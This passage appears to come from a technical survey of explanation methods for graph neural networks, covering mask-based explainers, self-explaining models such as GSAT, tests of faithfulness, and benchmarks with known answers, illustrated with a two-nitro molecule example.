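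Zorro uses a greedy search. It starts with an empty set, adds whichever node or feature raises the score most, and stops when the score reaches a chosen level, either 0.85 or 0.98 in the experiments. To save time, it considers only the ten most promising nodes and the ten most promising features at each step. With 100 random fillings per candidate, that comes to 2,000 runs of the model per step. Finding the smallest set that reaches the chosen level is NP-hard, and Zorro isn't guaranteed to find it.

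The method also works on the two-nitro example if it selects atoms and replaces each unselected atom with carbon, nitrogen or oxygen, with equal probability. N1 and N2 tie for the best first choice, with a score of 0.34. After N1, the best addition is one of its oxygens, which raises the score to 0.59, and adding the other oxygen raises it to 1. The random replacement is necessary because if the test deleted the unselected atoms instead, no single atom would change the label, and a greedy search would have no basis for choosing the first atom.

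Zorro can then exclude the atoms it has already selected and search again. Here the second search returns the right nitro group, so the user gets both reasons separately. A third search finds nothing, because keeping the two carbons gives a score of only about 0.07. Funke and colleagues add that combining several explanations can produce a counterfactual. This example fits, because removing both groups changes the label.

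Zorro's random values can produce graphs unlike any the GNN was trained on. Zorro draws each feature separately, so if a dataset records an atom's element as a row of yes-or-no features, one for each element, a random atom may be both carbon and oxygen. Zorro doesn't change the edges, though, so each node keeps the same number of neighbours.

### Where to cut

A soft mask ranks the edges but doesn't determine how many belong to the explanation. Amara and colleagues describe three ways to cut the mask: keep every edge above a threshold, keep a fixed share of the edges, or keep the top $k$. They use the top $k$ because only this method caps the number of edges for every graph and explainer, and people can take in only so many. They also say there is no such thing as a "good" size for an explanation. Self-explaining GNNs, which select a subgraph before they predict, also need a cut, and Azzolin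 and colleagues note that these models use either a threshold or the top $k$.

A size limit can also be part of the optimisation. Luo and colleagues suggest a penalty of $\max(0, \sum \hat e_{uv} - B)$, which is zero until the total edge value exceeds a budget $B$. But someone still has to choose $B$. In the experiments with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the size limit on synthetic graphs came from the known answer, which isn't available for a new molecule. On MUTAG the limit was 10 edges. A nitro group has two N–O bonds, so if a single nitro group is the reason for the label, a top-10 explanation includes at least eight other bonds even when the ranking is perfect.

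*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) argues against using a fixed size for every explanation, because the groups that make a molecule less soluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbons.

Funke and colleagues measure the size of a soft mask without cutting it. They divide each value by the total and take the entropy of the result, which is high when many elements have similar values. This allows comparisons between soft and hard masks, but it depends only on relative values, so a mask of 0.5 on every edge has the same size as a mask of 1 on every edge.

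Cutting a soft mask can also change the prediction it was optimised to keep. Suppose an explainer assigns 1 to O1–N1 and N2–O3, 0.45 to O2–N1 and N2–O4, and 0 to everything else. Each nitrogen receives 1.45, the pooled number is 0.9, and the label is positive. A threshold of 0.5 removes the two bonds with value 0.45, leaving one N–O bond in each group, and the label becomes negative.

Sarvmaili's MPGE (October 2026) deals with this by running the model on the hard masks themselves. For a sufficient explanation, it returns the shortest run of top-ranked edges that keeps the label and the required confidence. For a counterfactual, it learns a separate mask with a different loss. It then deletes the lowest-valued edge, then the lowest two, and so on, until the label changes or it reaches a limit. If none of these deletions changes the label, it reports a failure, but another set of the same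 size that it didn't try might still change the label.

For a sufficient explanation, MPGE's soft loss includes a prediction penalty only while the original label's probability is below the required level. Once the probability reaches that level, only the size terms matter. GNNExplainer's loss has no such threshold, so GNNExplainer may keep an edge that raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.96.

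The choice of cut can decide which explainer looks best. In an imaginary example, explainers A and B both score the bonds of the two-nitro graph. Explainer A gives 0.9 and 0.8 to the left nitro group's bonds, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 from left to right to the three bonds between the nitrogens, and 0.15 and 0.1 to the right nitro group's bonds. Explainer B gives 0.45 to O1–N1, 0.44 to N2–O3, 0.43 to O2–N1, 0.42 to N2–O4 and 0.1 to every other bond.

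| Cut | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | Sufficient only | Empty mask, neither |
| Top two | Sufficient only | Necessary only |
| Top three | Sufficient only | Sufficient and necessary |
| Shortest sufficient run from the top | 2 bonds | 3 bonds |
| Shortest label-changing deletion from the top | 6 bonds | 2 bonds |

A does better with the threshold and the shortest sufficient run, while B does better with the top three and the shortest deletion. The threshold result is weak evidence about the rankings, because doubling all of B's scores would leave its ranking unchanged but make the same threshold keep both nitro groups, and B would then pass both tests.

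Something similar can happen with real explainers. CF²'s success rate on BBBP rose sharply after Sarvmaili changed only the conversion to a hard mask. Comparing explanations of equal size removes some of the arbitrariness. Di Mauro and colleagues cut GNNExplainer's rankings to the number of arcs SubgraphX had selected on each graph. Deleting GNNExplainer's arcs changed the label more often than deleting SubgraphX's in seven of the nine completed comparisons. However, this uses the size that suited SubgraphX, and the result also depends on the measure. For a GCN on the Mutagenicity dataset, GNNExplainer led by 7.2 percentage points in label changes, but the two explainers did not clearly differ in how far the logit fell.

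### Keeping only one connected piece

Some methods also require the explanation to be connected. For functional groups, Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece. This assumes that a single region of the graph accounts for the label, and that this region is the piece with the most edges.

Either assumption can fail. If a graph is positive only when it contains both a grid and a house, trimming it to one of them loses the positive label. If a mask marks the two N–O bonds of a nitro group and, by mistake, three neighbouring bonds in a distant ring, the largest piece is the part of the ring, so trimming discards the nitro group and keeps the error. Running the model again after trimming would catch both problems. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* also argues against requiring connectivity, since a molecule's properties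 may depend on several groups scattered across it.

Luo and colleagues propose a gentler version for PGExplainer, although they left it out of their main experiments. For two edges that share a node $u$, it adds the penalty

$$-\big[(1 - \hat e_{uv})\log(1 - \hat e_{uw}) + \hat e_{uv}\log \hat e_{uw}\big],$$

which is small when both values are near 1 or both are near 0. This penalises each place where a marked edge meets an unmarked one. It doesn't actually require a single piece. In the two-nitro graph, the left nitro group has two such places, both groups together have four, and the whole graph has none. A strong penalty would therefore favour the whole graph or an empty mask over either of the more informative answers.

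Connected explanations are also useful in chemistry because they can be molecules in their own right. MPGE includes a separate search for such explanations, which Sarvmaili ran on BBBP. It cuts a single bond outside any ring, keeps one connected piece, and restores the missing hydrogens. It then accepts the piece only if RDKit, a chemistry software library, can represent it as a molecule with the right number of bonds at each atom. The search makes up to three such cuts in a row. In the two-nitro example, cutting C1–C2 leaves nitromethane, a real compound that still gets a positive label. Like SubgraphX, the search can't return the two nitro groups alone. RDKit's check also doesn't show that anyone could make the fragment, or that it resembles the training molecules.

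## Models that select their own subgraph

The explainers in the previous sections start from a finished model and look for a mask afterwards. Much of the trouble with masked graphs comes from that order, because the model never trained on fragments and its output on one may mean little. A self-explaining GNN builds the mask into the prediction. One part, the extractor $e$, scores the nodes or edges of $G$ and selects a subgraph $R = e(G)$. The other part, the classifier $g$, receives only $R$ and outputs the label, so the whole model is

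$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

The subgraph selector and the classifier are both GNNs, and they train together. The selected subgraph is both the classifier's input and the explanation, so no separate search is needed. The classifier also learns to classify subgraphs during training.

GSAT, discussed in the section on necessity, is a widely used example. Its paper, *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argues that an explainer for a fixed model can only adjust half of the system. In the paper's experiments on MUTAG, PGExplainer picked good subgraphs during the first five to ten rounds of training. After that its loss kept falling while its explanations got worse, and a user who doesn't already know the correct subgraph can't tell when to stop training. GSAT's accuracy was up to 5% higher than the best earlier methods', although lower accuracy had been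 a concern with self-explaining models.

### The GSAT loss, term by term

GSAT's extractor computes a probability $p_e$ for each edge $e$ from the vectors of its two end nodes. In each training pass, GSAT keeps each edge with probability $p_e$, and the classifier predicts from the edges that remain. Like PGExplainer, GSAT replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation so that the model can be trained by gradient descent.

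The aim is a subgraph that reveals as much as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the graph. In terms of mutual information, GSAT would like to minimise $-MI(R, Y) + \beta\, MI(R, G)$. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so it minimises an upper bound (up to a constant):

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid R)\big] \;+\; \beta \sum_{e} \Big[\, p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r} \Big].$$

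The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, averaged over the random subgraphs. It is low when the classifier assigns a high probability to the correct label.

The second term compares each $p_e$ with a fixed number $r$ chosen by the designer. The term is zero when $p_e = r$, because an edge that survives equally often in every graph carries no information about this one. It grows as $p_e$ moves away from $r$ in either direction. With $r = 0.7$, the term is 0.36 for an edge that always survives and 1.20 for an edge that never survives. The scores of unimportant edges therefore move towards 0.7 rather than 0, so a score of 0.7 means "irrelevant" even though it is above one half. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this term counts relative to accuracy.

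In the two-nitro example, suppose all seven bonds start at 0.7. The second term is then zero, but a random subgraph contains a complete nitro group only 74% of the time. Raising the two N–O bonds on the left to 1 guarantees a complete group and adds a penalty of $0.71\beta$. Raising all four N–O bonds to 1 increases the penalty to $1.43\beta$ without making a complete group any more likely.

### What these losses reward

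Other self-explaining GNNs penalise size openly. SMGNN, for example, adds the average score to its prediction loss, along with an entropy term that pushes scores towards 0 or 1. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that both kinds of loss have the same target. Under three conditions, the expected loss is lowest exactly when $R$ is a smallest sufficient subgraph for every input. The conditions are:

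- The extractor is hard, so each edge is either fully selected or fully unselected (in GSAT, a score of 1 or $r$).
- The whole model predicts every label correctly.
- The classifier, given any graph directly, returns that graph's true label.

The proof starts from perfect accuracy, which puts the prediction loss at its minimum. With hard scores, an unselected edge adds nothing to the loss and each selected edge adds the same amount, which is $\beta \log(1/r)$ in GSAT, so the rest of the loss is proportional to $|R|$. By the third condition, $R$ can keep the label only if that label is correct for $R$ on its own. The smallest subgraph that meets this condition therefore minimizes the loss.

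Once the scores are hard, GSAT's information penalty is a size penalty, though the GSAT paper presents it as an alternative to assumptions about size. The penalty does let explanations vary from one molecule to the next.

The models therefore inherit the strengths and weaknesses of smallest sufficient subgraphs only if their extractors can select those subgraphs. The theorem assumes an extractor expressive enough to do so, but a GNN isn't expressive enough in the two-nitro graph because, as with PGExplainer, symmetry gives the four N–O bonds the same score. A hard extractor of GSAT's kind must select all four bonds or none, which in this case leads it to the more informative explanation.

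### A mask that only encodes the label

The third condition is important but easy to overlook. Training pushes the two parts to predict correctly together, but it doesn't force the classifier to treat a subgraph on its own merits.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues use a dataset called RBGV to show what can happen. Each graph has up to 100 red and 100 blue nodes, joined at random, and the label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. One green node and one violet node, both without edges, also appear in every graph, so their presence carries no information about the label.

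Now consider this model:

| Input graph | Extractor selects | Classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | The green node | Negative |
| More blue nodes than red | The violet node | Positive |

The model always predicts correctly, but its explanation for a graph with 50 blue and 30 red nodes is a single violet node, which is irrelevant to the rule. The extractor receives the whole graph, compares the colours and determines the answer. It encodes that answer in its selection, and the classifier only has to decode it.

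The classifier's only input is $R$, but $R$ depends on all of $G$, so the prediction does too. Swapping green and violet in both parts of the model gives a second model with the same predictions and the opposite explanations.

Minimizing the loss does not rule out a model of this kind. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that, for GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs, such a model reaches the lowest possible expected loss, assuming hard scores and at least one selected node. Its prediction loss is zero, and its explanation is a single node, the smallest allowed.

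This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, because the classifier violates the theorem's third condition. A single violet node has no blue majority, so its true label is negative, but the classifier outputs "positive". If the classifier met the condition, the smallest explanation of a positive graph would be one blue node. The loss is the same for one blue node as for one violet node. The blue node isn't a good explanation of the model either, because it leaves out the comparison with the other 79 red and blue nodes.

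A second theorem shows that the code doesn't need special nodes that occur in every graph. It can use larger subgraphs, which can differ between graphs, as long as each subgraph belongs to only one class's code. If the code is never larger than the real reason for the label, its loss is no higher than the loss from marking that reason. For example, a nitro group has three atoms, so in a dataset where every molecule contains carbon and hydrogen, marking one carbon for "mutagenic" and one hydrogen for "not mutagenic" would give a lower loss than marking the group.

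### What ordinary training produces

These theorems show that a bad solution exists, but they don't show that gradient descent will find it. To see whether it does, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained several models with their usual losses and chose settings that favoured small explanations. They then checked the explanations with a new test, described below, which rejects an explanation if changing the rest of the graph can change the prediction. The last column of the table describes explanations from individual runs.

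| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Rejected | What the explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| RBGV, GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | About one red or one blue node |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | The whole sentence |

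MNISTsp contains handwritten digits converted to graphs of image regions. SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment, each with one comma and one full stop added as unconnected nodes.

In the SMGNN run on RBGV, the model marked the green and violet nodes when the label was negative and no nodes when it was positive, so the presence or absence of marks encoded the label. Nobody had asked for this encoding, and it cannot be detected from the accuracy, which was 98.9%. The rejection rate varied by about 20 points between runs, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

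GSAT's results on RBGV are less severe. It selects a red node for "negative" and a blue node for "positive". These are the right colours, and each node is a smallest sufficient subgraph under the true rule. So a high rejection rate doesn't always mean that the explanation is a code.

A third model, DIR, selects a fixed share of the nodes, and the theorems don't cover it. With a share of 1%, it still reached 98.0% accuracy on RBGV, and in one run it marked the violet node in every negative graph. On SST2P, with a share of 10%, one run consistently marked the comma and the full stop in negative sentences. A very small explanation can all but force a model to use a code, because a single node can't show a comparison of two colours.

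People can also produce such masks on purpose, so a tidy explanation from someone else's model is not evidence of how the model works.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The test that produced these rejection rates is the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It takes the largest change in the output over all graphs between $R$ and $G$:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big),$$

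where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. The test runs the whole model on each $G'$, including the extractor, which is how it can expose a code. If the explanation is the violet node and $G'$ has lost most of its blue nodes, the extractor switches to green and the label changes.

If the test checks every $G'$ and $d$ records only changes of label, an explanation passes if and only if it meets the main condition for a prime implicant explanation. Most graphs have too many $G'$ to check, so the practical version draws 50 at random. It always keeps $R$, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes. It rejects the explanation if any sample changes the label or gives an output close to fifty-fifty. Most other scores average over their samples, so many harmless changes can hide a rare harmful one.

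Several older scores have a blind spot on RBGV:

- Fid− keeps only the explanation. The green node alone has no blue majority, so the label stays negative and the explanation passes.
- Robust Fid− deletes only edges, but the label depends on counting nodes. No sample can change it.
- Fid+ removes the explanation. The classifier then has no code to decode, its output changes, and the green node appears necessary.

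The last problem affects necessity scores in general. The classifier needs the code, so removing it changes the output, even if the code reveals little about the reason for the label.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues compared the scores on explanations known to be bad and on others known to contain everything relevant. On RBGV, the bad explanations were green or violet nodes, and the good ones were all the nodes of the winning colour. The table shows the percentage of explanations rejected, as a range over three models.

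| Score | Bad, RBGV | Bad, MNISTsp | Good, RBGV | Good, MNISTsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 1 | 1–22 |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 0–1 | 1–15 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 76–93 | 35–86 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 1 | 1–7 |

One version of Suf replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph of the same class. This version gets RBGV almost exactly backwards. If the explanation is a violet node, the replacement comes from another positive graph and has a blue majority, so the label stays the same. If the explanation is all 50 blue nodes, the replacement might contain 80 red ones, which would flip the label. Suf's 99% on MNISTsp is less impressive because it also rejected many of the good explanations there.

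EST was the most consistent of the four, but it still missed about half of the bad explanations on RBGV, probably because it samples at random. For a graph with 50 blue and 30 red nodes, a random half of the nodes lacks a blue majority only about 1.7% of the time, so fifty draws have about a 57% chance of including at least one such case. With 80 blue and 20 red nodes, fifty draws almost never include one. More draws help somewhat, and for GSAT on RBGV a larger budget raised the rejection rate to about 65%. A search that removed blue nodes first would find the flaw at once, but designing it would require knowing in advance which nodes to remove.

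EST can also reject a sound explanation, because some of the graphs between $R$ and $G$ will be out of distribution. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this. They argue that an auditor who can't tell whether a prediction changed because evidence was removed or because the graph was out of distribution should prefer rejecting a sound explanation to accepting a deceptive one. In the MUTAG experiments, EST rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations and 75.2% of SMGNN's. Those explanations often marked single atoms that are weak evidence about mutagenicity, but nobody knows how many of the rejected explanations were sound.

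The opposite weakness is that EST doesn't detect superfluous parts. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes, because there is nothing between $R$ and $G$ to test. This is how GSAT got its perfect result on SST2P, where it gave nearly every word a score close to 1.

### How the rest of the graph reaches the classifier

The complement can influence the prediction through codes. In many self-explaining GNNs, it can also do so more directly, because the classifier's input contains more than the explanation shown to the user.

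*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of several models with random subgraphs of the same size. On BBBP, the model GISST had an unfaithfulness score of 0.22, where lower is better, while random subgraphs scored 0.15. GISST's score varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise, but an explanation built into the model ought to beat a random one easily. Other models did better than random on some datasets and no better on others.

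In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues trace the problem to four design choices.

**Soft scores.** An edge with a score of 0.6 may fall below the threshold for the explanation and still carry 60% of its message. Suppose the hand-built network receives scores of 1 for the left nitro group's bonds and 0.6 for the right group's. A threshold of 0.9 leaves only the left group in the explanation, but the right group still contributes 0.2 of the pooled number, 1.2.

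An edge mask leaves every atom in the pooling step, so a classifier that relies on the number of oxygens could still get the count there even if the mask removed every bond. Pooling only over the explanation, or weighting each node by its score, addresses this.

Some classifiers receive the vectors that the extractor computed instead of the original node features. Message passing in the extractor has already mixed information from the complement into the vector of every node in $R$, so a mask applied afterwards can't remove it.

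**Long-range connections.** Some GNNs add a virtual node linked to all the others, which can carry information between any two parts of the graph.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues examined six models, and each had at least one of the four leaks. The researchers closed the leaks one at a time and measured accuracy and faithfulness, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results. In the LECI and CIGA rows, the test graphs differed systematically from the training graphs.

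| Model and dataset | Change | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LECI, coloured digits | Pool over explanation | 26 → 58 | 48 → 58 |
| CIGA, coloured digits | Original features | 23 → 13 | 36 → 49 |
| RAGE, BBBP | Hard scores | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| GSAT, Motif2 | Hard scores | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| LECI, sentence sentiment | Pool over explanation | 83 → 82 | 26 → 13 |

Changing the pooling was the safest repair. It raised faithfulness in ten of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four, excluding two datasets where a small explanation may not exist. When the selected subgraph is poor, however, closing a leak can lower accuracy, because the model loses information it had relied on. Hard scores worked well for RAGE. But their exact zeros provide little signal for gradient descent, and GSAT trained so poorly with them on Motif2 that even its accuracy on the training graphs fell to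 around 50%.

On the two datasets set aside, one of sentence sentiment and one of drug-like molecules, the models gave nearly the same score to every part of the graph, and an ordinary GNN with no extractor did about as well. Forcing such a model to rely on a small subgraph mostly removes information useful for the prediction.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues point out that even with every leak closed, changing the complement can still change the prediction, because the extractor may select a different $R$. The green-and-violet model is an extreme case. Its prediction depends entirely on the nodes it leaves out, even when it has hard scores, pools only over the selected node and uses original features.

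### Superfluous edges and explanations that change

A strong size penalty encourages codes, but with a weak one, a model can give high scores to edges it doesn't need. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attribute differences between the explanations from copies of a model trained from different random starts to this redundancy, because each copy picks different unneeded edges. For example, one copy might mark both nitro groups and the bond N1–C1, while another marks both groups and C1–C2.

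Tuning usually makes this worse, because developers choose the strength of the penalty by checking accuracy on held-out graphs, and a few superfluous edges rarely lower accuracy. A penalty that is right for one graph in a dataset may also be too weak for another. Tai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is hard to eliminate and suggest combining several copies of the model and treating edges on which the copies disagree as unreliable. Using five copies takes about five times as much computation as using one.

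Even a single copy of a model can give inconsistent explanations. When given its own explanation as input, it may drop some of the edges it had selected or select others. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong et al., 2026) connects this inconsistency to faithfulness and proposes training models to reproduce their own explanations. The reasoning is that if $R$ contains the evidence for the prediction, the model should select the same evidence when given $R$ as input.

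*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (May 2026) examines why the scores change between passes. The direct cause is that the extractor scores an edge from the vectors of its end nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours. In the second pass, the mask has weakened or removed some of those messages, which changes the vectors and therefore the scores.

This doesn't explain why some scores hardly move. On BA-2Motifs, scores were mostly stable for edges in the motif that determines the label, but shifted for some of the other edges. The paper's hypothesis is that a trained extractor reliably gives high scores to edges with certain features and low scores to edges with certain others. It would not have learned a definite score for the remaining edges, so their scores would depend on what surrounds them.

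The size penalty affects how many edges fall into each group. Under a weak penalty, undecided edges can keep high scores. A stronger penalty forces the model to lower the scores of more unimportant edges, and if it is too strong, even the important edges no longer score reliably high. In an experiment with SMGNN, accuracy was about 95% to 97% under weak penalties but fell to 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at 1. At the highest weight, the scores of important edges followed their surroundings at least as closely as those of unimportant edges.

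That pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The evidence is a correlation between the change in an edge's score and the changes in neighbouring edges' scores. Neighbouring edges share a node, so the extractor scores them from partly the same input. Some correlation would appear even if the edges didn't fall into three groups.

The practical proposal, Self-Denoising, doesn't depend on the hypothesis being right. It runs the extractor twice and lowers the scores of edges that changed. With $m_e^{(1)}$ and $m_e^{(2)}$ for the two scores of edge $e$,

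$$\tilde m_e = \max\Big(0,\ \big(1 - \eta\,|m_e^{(1)} - m_e^{(2)}|\big)\, m_e^{(1)}\Big).$$

Suppose N1–C1 scores 0.9 in the first pass and 0.5 in the second, while O1–N1 scores 0.8 both times. With $\eta = 1$, N1–C1 falls to 0.54 and O1–N1 stays at 0.8, so O1–N1 now ranks higher. Any $\eta$ above 0.28 would change the order, but a very large $\eta$ alters the graph so much that the classifier's output may change.

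The corrected scores agreed better with the known answers in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, and required only 4% to 6% more computation. The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points, and many were below one. The correction had a mixed effect on Fid−, the share of predictions that change when only the explanation remains. For the GAT model on a mutagenicity dataset, Fid− rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

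A stable explanation can still be a bad one. If the green-and-violet model receives only its green node as a new input, there is no blue majority, so the extractor selects the green node again. The violet node is not stable, because the extractor would then select the green node, which is no longer in the input. A model that marks the whole graph is also stable, since its second input is the same as its first.

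## Checking a mask against a known answer

The scores in the earlier sections come from running the model again or training another copy of it. A different check compares the mask with a reference mask, an answer that someone chose in advance. For the two-nitro example, the reference might be both nitro groups.

This comparison mixes up the two questions from the first section: which part of the graph the model used, and which part causes the label in the world. A mask is faithful if it identifies the part the model used, and plausible if it matches the answer that people, or the makers of a dataset, consider right. A reference mask usually records the plausible answer, so it tests faithfulness only if the model relies on the same part of the graph.

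Researchers disagree about what an explanation should show. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, including any learned patterns that differ from human labels. Zhang and colleagues want explanations to identify the actual cause of a chemical property, such as the part of a molecule that makes it an antibiotic.

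### Where reference masks come from

The easiest way to know the correct mask is to generate graphs with a planted motif. Each graph in BA-2Motifs has a random base of 20 nodes and a five-node motif, either a house or a cycle, and the reference mask marks the motif. ShapeGGen, a graph generator introduced in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022), also plants motifs. Zhang and colleagues used it to make two datasets of 750 graphs each, TRIANGLE and PENTAGON, in which half the graphs contain the motif. They made each negative graph by generating a positive one and removing a random edge from every motif, so that the two classes would otherwise look alike.

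For real molecules, the reference comes from chemistry. The labels in MUTAG come from the Ames test, which checks whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria. Zhang and colleagues took a list of substructures that occur mostly in mutagenic compounds, such as a nitro group on an aromatic ring. They dropped every mutagenic molecule with none of these substructures and every non-mutagenic molecule with at least one. This left 4,592 molecules, of which 2,252 were mutagenic. In the fluoride-carbonyl dataset, the reference is the fluoride atoms and carbonyl groups (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). Applying the same filter and removing surplus negatives cut that dataset from 8,671 molecules to 1,946.

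After filtering, the listed substructures predict the label perfectly, but a model might still use another feature that correlates with them. The filter also discards mutagenic molecules that contain none of the listed substructures. These molecules must be mutagenic for some other reason, so they could show that the list is incomplete.

In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) combine real molecules with a range of tasks where the reasons behind the labels are known. They found limitations in existing explainers on these tasks too, so the problems aren't confined to artificial graphs.

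### Scoring the overlap

A common score for hard masks is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index. For an explanation $R$ and a reference $R^*$,

$$\text{IoU}(R, R^*) = \frac{|R \cap R^*|}{|R \cup R^*|}.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the masks share nothing. The table shows the score for the atoms of the two-nitro example, with two possible references.

| Explanation | Reference: both groups | Reference: left group |
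|---|---|---|
| Left nitro group | 0.50 | 1 |
| Right nitro group | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both nitro groups | 1 | 0.50 |
| The whole graph | 0.75 | 0.38 |

If the reference is both groups, a mask covering the whole graph scores higher than a mask covering one group, because six of the eight atoms belong to the reference. If the reference is only the left group, a mask covering the left group gets the best possible score and a mask covering the right group gets the worst, even though the two masks are equivalent by symmetry.

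An IoU means little without a baseline. In BA-2Motifs, marking all 25 nodes gives an IoU of 5/25, or 0.20, so an explainer that scores 0.20 does no better than marking every node.

For soft masks, many papers report the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which is the probability that a random edge from the reference ranks above a random edge from outside it. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, five of them in the motif, and an explainer ranks five wrong edges first and the motif's edges next. Each motif edge outranks 90 of the 95 others, so the ROC AUC is about 0.95. But the top five edges, the ones a user would see, include none of the motif.

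Himmelhuber and colleagues found this kind of gap in explanations of node labels. GNNExplainer had a ROC AUC of 0.98 for two types of node, but the area under its precision–recall curve was only 0.69 for one type and 0.51 for the other. That curve tracks how many of the top-ranked edges belong to the reference, so a large number of correctly ignored edges doesn't inflate it. For the second type of node, raising the limit on the mask's size from six edges to 20 increased the share of reference edges found from 0.51 to 0.82. Himmelhuber and colleagues object to setting this limit from the size of the known motif, because that gives the explainer part of the answer.

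### When the reference is wrong for the model

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue that a mismatch between a mask and the reference may not be due to an error in the explainer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections, several of which apply to BA-2Motifs.

One objection is that the reference may contain redundant evidence. A house is a square with a triangle on top. If the base graph has no triangles, a model can tell houses from cycles by detecting a triangle, without using the other two nodes of the house. A perfectly faithful mask would then mark only three of the five reference nodes and get an IoU of 0.6. Himmelhuber and colleagues found similar redundancy in their node-label task, where the triangle or the square alone usually led to the same prediction as the full house.

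Redundancy between whole motifs causes the same problem. Wang and Shen (2022) note in *GNNInterpreter* that comparing an explanation with only one of several correct answers can produce misleadingly weak results. The right nitro group's score of 0 in the table is an example.

A second objection concerns bias terms, the constants that a network adds regardless of its input. They let a model output "cycle" by default and switch to "house" only when it finds evidence of a house. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds GNNs out of decision trees so that people can read their rules, found a model that had learned what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". The model's explanations matched the reference for houses but not for cycles.

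Together, the two objections can lower the score a lot. Suppose a model outputs "house" when it detects a triangle and "cycle" otherwise. A faithful explainer would score 0.6 on each house graph. On each cycle graph it would return an empty mask, which scores 0 against the five-node reference. With equal numbers of both graphs, the average IoU is 0.3, even though every mask is faithful to the model.

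A trivial method, such as marking a node's nearest neighbours, may also match the reference without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. A program that highlights every nitro group would match a nitro-group reference perfectly, even if the model were untrained. Agarwal and colleagues note that in some existing benchmarks, choosing random nodes or edges is enough to recover the reference.

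Faber and colleagues also warn about models that perform poorly on the task. If a model never learned to find nitro groups, no explainer should report that it uses them. High accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an accurate model may rely on a different rationale from the reference one.

### A reference for something missing

A negative TRIANGLE graph is negative because it lacks certain edges, and a mask can't mark a missing edge. The dataset's makers therefore have a few choices for the known answer, all unsatisfying.

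A benchmark can use an empty reference for such a label, which fits the earlier result that the empty mask is the only smallest sufficient subgraph. But any non-empty explanation then has an IoU of 0, however small it is, and an empty explanation gives 0/0, which the benchmark has to define as a perfect score. An explainer that always returns the top 30% of nodes therefore scores 0 on every graph in the class.

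They could instead mark what remains of the broken triangle, which is a path of three nodes. This at least shows where an edge is missing. But the rest of the graph may contain many identical paths that were never part of a triangle, and nothing would lead the model to treat those differently.

The simplest choice is to score masks only on positive graphs, because a class defined by the absence of a motif has no motif for the mask to match. Giving each class its own motif, as BA-2Motifs does, does not always solve this. The model in *DT+GNN* recognized one of the two classes by the absence of the other's motif.

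### Several accepted answers, or a model with known reasoning

One way to handle redundancy is to accept more than one reference mask. Agarwal and colleagues score an explanation by its highest overlap with any accepted mask. In the two-nitro example, if the accepted masks are the left group and the right group, marking either group alone scores 1 and marking both scores 0.5. If a mask of both groups together is also accepted, all three explanations score 1. Whoever chooses the accepted masks therefore has to decide whether a mask should show one sufficient reason or every reason.

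Another response is to design the data so that fewer problems arise. Faber and colleagues made three benchmarks (infection, community and saturation) to avoid the pitfalls they had described. Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid redundant references, references that trivial methods can find, and tasks that GNNs learn poorly. These designs make the reference a better guess about what a model will use, but someone still has to check that a particular model uses it.

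A third approach is to control the model. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces MixMotif, a dataset in which a setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the base graph is associated with the motif that determines the label. At $\gamma = 0$ there is no association, but at higher values a model can often guess the label from the base graph and ignore the motif. The paper trains one model at $\gamma = 0$ and another at $\gamma = 0.7$, tunes the explainers on the first, and then applies them to the second to see whether they expose the bias.

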